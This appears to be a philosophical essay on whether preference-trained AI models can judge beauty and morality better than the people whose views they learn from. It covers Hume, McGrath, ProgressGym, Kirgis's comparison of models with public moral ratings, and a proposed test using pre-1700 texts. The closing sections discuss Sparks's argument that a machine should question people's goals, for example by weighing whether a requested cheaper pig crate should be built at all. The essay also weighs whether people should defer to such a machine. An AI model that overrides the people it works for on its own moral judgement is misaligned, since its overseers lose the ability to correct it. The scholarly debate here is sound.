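Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, suggests that preference training turns Hume's standard into an industrial process, with thousands of raters as the true judges. This description would fit well if companies chose raters for their delicacy, practice and freedom from prejudice. But the method works the same way whoever the raters are, so if they are ordinary users, it collects what ordinary users like.

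On some dispositional theories of beauty, popular liking is a good standard if people respond under suitable conditions. A rater who is paid to compare hundreds of answers and reads each one once probably doesn't meet those conditions. Hume warns that a florid kind of beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. A rater may never see an answer often enough to tire of it, although users will. Axios' *AI's taste test* mentions purple websites and the construction "it's not X, it's Y" as familiar signs of AI tastelessness. Perhaps both seemed attractive to the first few people who saw them.

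Preference training also handles reasonable differences in taste badly. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the true judges' joint verdict sets the standard of taste because it includes their blameless differences, not because they agree. On this reading, the joint verdict on Ovid and Horace would record that some good judges prefer one and some the other. The usual scoring formula loses this information because it treats an even split between firm preferences the same as general indifference.

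Jiang and Chen's results provide some evidence that popular preference and expert judgement differ. PickScore and HPSv2, which were trained on people's preferences among pictures, agreed with the experts only weakly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the guided models did much worse without the original picture and the requested style, and PickScore and HPSv2 may also have lacked some of this information.

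Karim tested whether ordinary users separate beauty from usefulness. He had 117 people rate texts in which four leading models explained an economic concept, drafted an email to a manager and helped plan a holiday. Ratings for clarity, tone and conciseness correlated so closely with those for prose quality and originality that a single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation. Users who thought a text more beautiful weren't willing to pay significantly more for it, though they knew the bidding rules and never had to pay what they bid.

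One explanation is that people who like a text rate everything about it highly. If so, a model trained on their preferences would learn what they like in general and very little about beauty. But clarity may be most of what makes an email beautiful. The result might be different for poems.

A company can instead use experts as its standard. In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Opus 4.7 as more "tasteful" in professional work such as slides and interfaces. A spokesperson told Axios that its output was closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". Expert approval is closer to Hume's standard than popularity is, because an experienced designer has practice and has compared many designs. But she may still share the fashions of her profession, and one practitioner's opinion isn't a joint verdict.

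People can also test whether slides and interfaces serve their purpose. If a designer calls a page excellent and most visitors can't find the button they need, her judgement was at least partly wrong. This check is better than the key in one respect, because it measures how well the work does its job and not only what is in it. It wouldn't help with a poem, for which the nearest equivalent is to see whether people still read it in a hundred years.

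## Being right where the sources are wrong

A model that tracks wrongness and one that only reproduces its community's opinion give different answers only where the community is mistaken. In the example of the 101 judges, the community was mistaken on the biased fifth of cases.

Suppose most people in a society accept keeping pigs in crates too small to turn round in, and a model classifies this as wrong. If the practice is wrong, the model has avoided an error in its sources; if not, the model is mistaken. In the example of the judges, we stipulated where the majority erred, but we can't do that here. Someone has to know whether the practice is wrong, and most of the people available to decide belong to the society that accepts it.

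### The weather forecaster and the moral expert

We can check a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology. If she gives a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we count how many were wet. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that we have no such "independent check for moral expertise", meaning one that isn't itself seriously controversial (quoted in Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). Lackey adds that people who disagree about one moral question often disagree about many related ones, and about who the experts are.

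In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) writes that we use our own moral judgement to decide whose judgement is good. We therefore tend to credit people who agree with us, and rarely think that someone who often contradicts us has a better sense of right and wrong. Engineers have the same problem when they grade a model by their own verdicts, and further training may then remove answers that the model got right and they got wrong.

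A reliable check would be very useful. Lackey discusses an argument by Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski that if someone is a better judge than you, and you have no other relevant information, you should adopt her verdict every time. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time. Rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green only about 75% of the time, which would make them right less often:

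0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Similarly, someone who knew that a model was the better moral judge might do worse by overruling it whenever its answer felt wrong. But Lackey objects that deferring to an authority in this way leaves people defenceless. If a woman treats her pastor as a moral authority and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, deference requires her to set aside all her evidence that he is wrong. A user who deferred to a chatbot in the same way would have no defence against its worst answers.

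McGrath also finds it puzzling that taking someone's word about morals seems odd. If there are moral facts that aren't obvious, some people should be better at discovering them, and asking those people should be no stranger than asking a geographer where a town is. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that relying on a moral expert seems suspicious for the same reason as relying on an epistemic peer, who is no better placed to know than you are. If that is right, there might be nothing odd about deferring to a model we had good grounds to consider a better judge than ourselves, though McGrath's checking problem is that such grounds are hard to get.

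### Agreed cases, coherence and later acceptance

One response is to test a model on cases everyone agrees about and, if it passes, trust it on the others. We check a calculator this way, with sums we can do ourselves. Such a test would catch a model that approved of genocide for the sake of jobs. McGrath also thinks that comparing our moral opinions with other people's can help calibrate our judgement.

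But agreed cases are exactly the ones where a tracker and a copier give the same answers, at least if the community is right about them. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be either, and that either would pass her test with probability 0.99. After the model passes, she should think:

P(tracker | pass) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5

She has good evidence that the model isn't hopeless, but no evidence about which kind it is.

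Including some cases that people still dispute might help. McGrath has argued that, on controversial moral questions, we have no reason to think our opponents are more likely to be wrong than we are. Sherman (2014) replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reject this claim about those two issues. If he is right, a tester could count one side's answer as correct before everyone accepts it. But she would need a reason beyond her own conviction, because her opponents are convinced too.

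Another response is to look for coherence. Rawls's method of working from both principles and cases aims at *reflective equilibrium*, in which the two fit together. A model that used this method might notice that its raters' exception for outsiders conflicts with its principle that hurting people is wrong. But there is usually more than one way to remove a conflict. Since slavery forces people to work without pay, these three claims can't all be true:

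- It is wrong to force people to work without pay.
- Slaves are people.
- Slavery is permissible.

An abolitionist gives up the last claim, but a slave-owner can make his views just as consistent by restricting the first to free people or denying the second. McGrath points out more generally that reflective equilibrium is compatible with a great deal of bad moral reasoning. She thinks the method works only if some of the judgements we start from are already knowledge, or at least justified.

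Lackey describes how someone raised among white supremacists can fail to correct the community's teachings. Such a person examines those teachings using beliefs that come from the same community, so the teachings tend to survive, and the more insular the community, the more likely they are to survive. A model trained only on that community's writing would have the same problem, which is Street's worry about using contaminated judgements to correct one another.

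Coherence is more useful when a moral mistake depends on a factual one. If slave-owners claim that their slaves are content, a model can compare this claim with records of escapes and revolts. McGrath thinks observation can count against moral beliefs too, but that it can also mislead. If a woman believes that her neighbour would never do anything seriously wrong, then learns that he does something she considers seriously wrong, she may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. In a society where otherwise decent people own slaves, this reasoning makes slavery look better than it is. A model trained on affectionate biographies of slave-owners could make the same mistake.

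The remaining response is to wait and see whether people come to accept the model's judgement, much as critics take lasting admiration as evidence that a poem is good. This test would vindicate the abolitionists. But we judge past changes by our present views, so any change towards those views will look like progress.

A model could also cause the acceptance that is supposed to show it was right. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *ProgressGym* that opinionated language models change their users' views, and they worry that models will entrench a society's present moral mistakes. If millions of people ask the same chatbot about pigs for twenty years and end up agreeing with it, their agreement is not independent evidence for its view.

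### A test with old texts

Researchers could avoid both the wait and the model's influence on opinion by using a moral change that has already happened. They would train a network from scratch on text written before a certain date, say 1700, and on nothing later. They would then ask it about practices that people have since reconsidered:

| Practice | Usual verdict before 1700 | Usual verdict today | What the answer tests |
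|---|---|---|---|
| Owning slaves | Permissible | Wrong | Whether the model can condemn what its sources accepted |
| Never going to church | Wrong | Permissible | Whether it can accept what its sources condemned |
| Murdering someone for money | Wrong | Wrong | Whether it can make basic moral distinctions |

The test needs to include practices people have come to accept as well as ones they have come to condemn, because a model that condemned everything would be right about slavery. If a model regularly gave today's verdict on both kinds, it would not just be reproducing the majority opinion of the people who wrote its training text. It could not have copied our opinion either, because its training text included nothing we wrote.

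The network would have to learn to answer questions, and using modern examples or raters for this could also give it modern values. The researchers could avoid this by using question-and-answer books from before 1700, or by giving the model the start of a period dialogue to continue.

Old texts also contain dissenters. In 1688, for example, a small group of settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. Suppose 5% of the passages that judge slavery condemn it. A model that reproduced this mix of opinions would condemn slavery in about 5% of its answers, so a rate of 60% would need another explanation. The explanation might just be how the question is asked. People who accept a practice seldom ask whether it is wrong, so the question may resemble the dissenters' writing and lead the model to continue in their style. The researchers should therefore ask in many ways.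 They could also remove every passage that condemns slavery, train a second model on the rest, and see whether it still condemns slavery.

The Germantown protest appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us, which slave-owners knew from their Bibles. The second model could combine this rule with travellers' descriptions of slave ships. To find out whether it had, the researchers could leave those descriptions out of a further round of training, or change the case so that the worker has freely agreed to work for wages. If the model still condemned the arrangement in the changed case, it was probably not responding to the lack of consent.

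Success would not prove that the model had detected wrongness, because the test treats today's opinion as the correct answer, and that opinion is a sentiment too. A tester in the 1920s might have taken growing support for forced sterilisation as moral progress, and marked down a model trained on older text for failing to predict it. The test is only as good as our reasons for thinking a given change was an improvement. Those reasons are very strong for the turn against slavery, but the test would be most useful on questions where we are less sure.

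### What ProgressGym did

Qiu and colleagues instead used old texts to test whether training methods can keep up with changing values or anticipate them. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English, and produced a smaller and a larger model for each of nine centuries. Each of the 18 models stood in for the people of its century. To measure a model's values, the team asked it 5,104 questions and summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions.

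They then set three tasks for an AI system that learns from one century's stand-in after another:

- *Follow:* keep its values close to those of the current century.
- *Predict:* move its values closer to those of later centuries.
- *Coevolve:* influence the stand-in, which is itself trained on the AI's output, in the direction of later centuries.

Some of the training methods retrained the AI on each new century's preferences. Others forecast how those preferences would change and trained it on the forecast, like seeing support for a practice fall from 60% to 40% and training on 20%.

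Forecasting had mixed results. On the prediction task, the best method without forecasting scored 31.7 and the best with forecasting scored 31.3. Under one of the two kinds of preference training, though, forecasting raised the best score on this task from 23.3 to 29.5. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

Their models can't be used for the test with old texts. Each began as Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern writing, and the team then trained it further on text from one century. If the seventeenth-century model condemned slavery, that judgement might come from the modern writing. The team also found that the models reflected historical values only to a limited extent.

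Training a network from scratch on the historical texts would remove the modern influence but leave much less to learn from. The 38 gigabytes covering all nine centuries contain between six and seven billion words, at about six characters a word, whereas companies often train models on trillions. A network trained only on the texts from before 1700 might fail to condemn slavery simply because it was poor at reasoning.

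The prediction task also rewards closeness to later values, whether they are better or worse, because Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress. This is different from measuring moral insight. A forecaster who noticed that a society was becoming crueller could correctly predict its later values without finding any reason to share them.

### When models move away from public opinion

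If better models were discovering moral truths that most people miss, we would expect them to disagree with the public more as they improved. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found such a pattern. He asked 21 models to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short descriptions, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

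The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they were harsher about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap was largest for loyalty violations, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Almost every AI company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller and earlier ones.

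The models may be right about the employee. Perhaps people overrate loyalty because natural selection favoured groups whose members stuck together, and the models, which judge the joke by whom it hurts, are correct that it hurts hardly anyone. Or the models may be wrong because they overlook how much colleagues rely on each other not to run the company down in public.

The difference may also come from the companies' training choices. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train models to value. Models from the same company also tended to resemble each other, as this explanation would predict. It is compatible with either of the others, since a company could train a model towards a true view of loyalty or a false one. But if the company would have trained the model the same way whatever the truth about loyalty, the model would be right only by luck.

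The better models may instead have been copying a different group of people more accurately. The people who write online and rate chatbots' answers aren't a representative sample of Americans, so a model could move away from the American average by getting better at predicting them. American opinion may also have changed since 2015, in which case some of the gap reflects that change rather than a difference between people and models.

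Kirgis calls his results preliminary. He notes that the samples were small and that the study can't identify what caused the differences. The trend with capability comes from a chart that compresses the ratings into two dimensions. The newest models in the study date from about spring 2025.

Researchers could narrow down the explanations by comparing a model before and after preference training, as in the test with offensive jokes. If only the trained version is lenient about disloyalty, the raters or the company's instructions are the likely cause. They could also vary whether the employee had promised to keep quiet, to see whether the model responds to the facts that might make disloyalty wrong. Neither experiment would settle how wrong disloyalty is when it harms nobody.

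### Better by our own lights

Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that AI could come to make better moral choices than we do by standards we already accept. He begins with the problem of how a machine should interpret a moral principle, and thinks that each of the usual solutions fails:

- Engineers can fix one strict interpretation. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot lets a child drown and saves a man because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower, which strikes the man as inhuman.
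- They can leave the interpretation open. In the same film, a computer that must protect people from harm decides to enslave them for their own good.
- They can let the machine learn from how people behave. It will then probably learn our moral failures too and, if it is more capable than we are, magnify them.

Arvan thinks people solve this problem by "mental time-travel" (simulating different possible pasts and futures) and by negotiating with each other about what a principle requires. Ted, for instance, might imagine facing Ed after letting him down, and they might agree that a promise to help with the harvest doesn't cover emergencies. A machine with more processing power could consider more possibilities, so Arvan expects it to do this more reliably than we do.

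This partly avoids McGrath's problem, because people could recognise some of the machine's improvements by their own standards. Ed may not have thought about emergencies when he accepted the promise, but he can see that the exception is reasonable once someone mentions it.

The strongest objection is that our own moral standards may be bad. Slave-owners could negotiate carefully about what fairness requires while leaving out the slaves. A machine that learned from them that only slave-owners' agreement matters would produce a more consistent defence of slavery. That would repeat the failure that Arvan himself predicts for machines that learn from our behaviour.

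Arvan could reply that slave-owners also accepted the rule that they should treat others as they wanted to be treated, and that a machine could show them what the rule implied. This might persuade some of them, but others would restrict the rule to free people and then approve of the result by their own standards. Arvan's argument is convincing for mistakes that people would admit if they thought harder, but it gives much less reason to expect a machine to correct mistakes in the standards themselves.

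### Machines that question our preferences

Sparks wants machines to be able to question those standards. He criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour, and then try to satisfy those preferences. Sparks objects that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender, and that we now collectively prefer to treat animals horrifically. He thinks evil preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them.

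Training a machine to predict human moral verdicts would not solve this. Like Talat and colleagues, Sparks objects that such a machine would only copy particular people at a particular time, which "risks calcifying moral thought". He thinks a good general-purpose AI has to be able to question whether pursuing any goal would be right, even when it is certain that people want it to. For example, an AI asked to design a cheaper pig crate could consider whether anyone should build one.

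Sparks admits he doesn't know how to build such a machine. Engineers often train an AI agent by giving it a numerical reward to maximise, and an agent with a fixed reward can't question whether that reward is worth pursuing. Making the agent uncertain about its reward seems more promising to him, but if the uncertainty is only about what people want, the agent still can't ask whether they are right to want it. He sees no reason to think the problem is insoluble.

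A more serious objection is that a machine able to question a standard may not be able to improve it. If it can question how we treat pigs, it can also question the ban on torture. Sparks accepts that making moral judgements doesn't guarantee making correct ones. People would therefore have to decide which of the machine's conclusions to accept, which brings back McGrath's problem: the machine can't correct them if they overrule it whenever they disagree, but if they always defer to it, they have no protection from its mistakes.

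The machine could help by giving reasons. McGrath notes that people who rely purely on an expert's word can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Suppose the machine's reason is that pigs suffer in crates much as dogs would, and that we would never keep dogs that way. People can check whether pigs do suffer this way, then consider whether any difference between pigs and dogs justifies treating them differently. They would still rely on their own moral judgement, but on a narrower question than whether to trust the machine. This only works if they pay attention to the reasons, but in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none.
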